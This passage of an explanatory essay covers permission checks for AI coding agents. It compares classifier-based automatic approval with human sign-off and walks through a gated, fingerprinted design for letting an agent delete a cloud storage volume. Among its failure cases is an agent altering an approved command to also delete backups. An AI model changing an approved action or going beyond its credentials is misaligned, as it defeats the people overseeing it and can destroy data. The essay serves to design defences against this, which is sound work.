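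OpenAI argues that a developer running several agents can't stop every few minutes to approve a visit to a website. Automatic checks may also improve safety by covering some commands that nobody was checking. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands. In its automatic mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest of these standing permissions, such as one that allows any Python program, and sends the commands to the classifier.

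Wang and colleagues argue against relying on AI judges because a user's request is often too vague to settle whether an action is allowed. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether the agent may empty a table to do it. The missing information may be known only to the user, so a better model would not necessarily help. A fixed rule such as "read only files in this folder" leaves much less to interpret.

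They also argued from industry practice, noting that none of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026 relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument has weakened now that Anthropic has made its automatic mode the default on several plans, but their point about missing information still holds.

Automated checks and human approval suit different commands. Reading files, running tests and editing code that has a saved earlier version are common and easy to undo, so an automated check is enough. Deleting live data is rare and may be impossible to undo in time, so a person should approve it. A fixed list should determine which commands need approval. If the AI reviewer chose them instead, the person would never see the dangerous commands it missed.

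The list of guarded commands should depend on whether the company can reverse the effect in time, because people disagree about what feels risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions as three different kinds of reviewer, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. A fixed list will still miss some dangerous commands, particularly those hidden inside scripts, so the agent's credential shouldn't allow it to delete live data by any route.

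### Deleting a volume, from proposal to execution

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to reduce its storage costs. The agent finds a database volume called vol-31, classifies it as left over from a test in May, and proposes to delete it.

The agent's credential lets it list volumes and send proposals, but not delete anything, even with a force flag. Each proposal goes to the gate, which looks up the volume's owner, last use and backups in the provider's records. If a program has written to the volume in the past 30 days, the gate rejects the proposal without asking anyone.

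Otherwise the gate sends the request to the team that owns the volume. A team member sees the provider's facts, checks the company's inventory, and writes down what the volume contains and what depends on it. The gate then shows them the agent's reason. If they approve, their device signs the fingerprint of this one command, and the approval lasts ten minutes. The executor then compares the fingerprints, and the server checks once more that nothing is using the volume and deletes it in the same step.

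Suppose the agent means to delete vol-31 but writes vol-13. If vol-13 holds live orders, the first check, which looks at whether the volume is in use, stops the command. If it holds last year's accounts, which nobody has opened since January, the command passes that check. But the gate sends the request to vol-13's owner, the finance team, instead of the developers who ran the test. The finance team knows what the volume contains and has no reason to expect its deletion.

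A belief that has become outdated needs a different safeguard. Suppose the finding about vol-31 was correct at 9:00, and the owner confirmed it and approved the deletion at 9:15. At 9:18 a colleague connects a new reporting program to the volume. The command hasn't changed, so its fingerprint still matches when the executor receives it at 9:20, and only the server's final check can stop the deletion.

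The agent might also change the command after getting approval, for example by adding an option that deletes the volume's backups too, to save more money. Nothing is connected to the backups, so a check for live connections would not stop this. But the changed command no longer matches the approved fingerprint, so the executor does not run it.

All of these checks could still pass if the company's inventory wrongly described vol-31 as test data and the volume's owner believed it. A provider that keeps deleted volumes for a few days, as Railway now does for 48 hours, gives the company a chance to recover the data. If the shop uses the volume only at the end of each year, that period may end before anyone notices the deletion.
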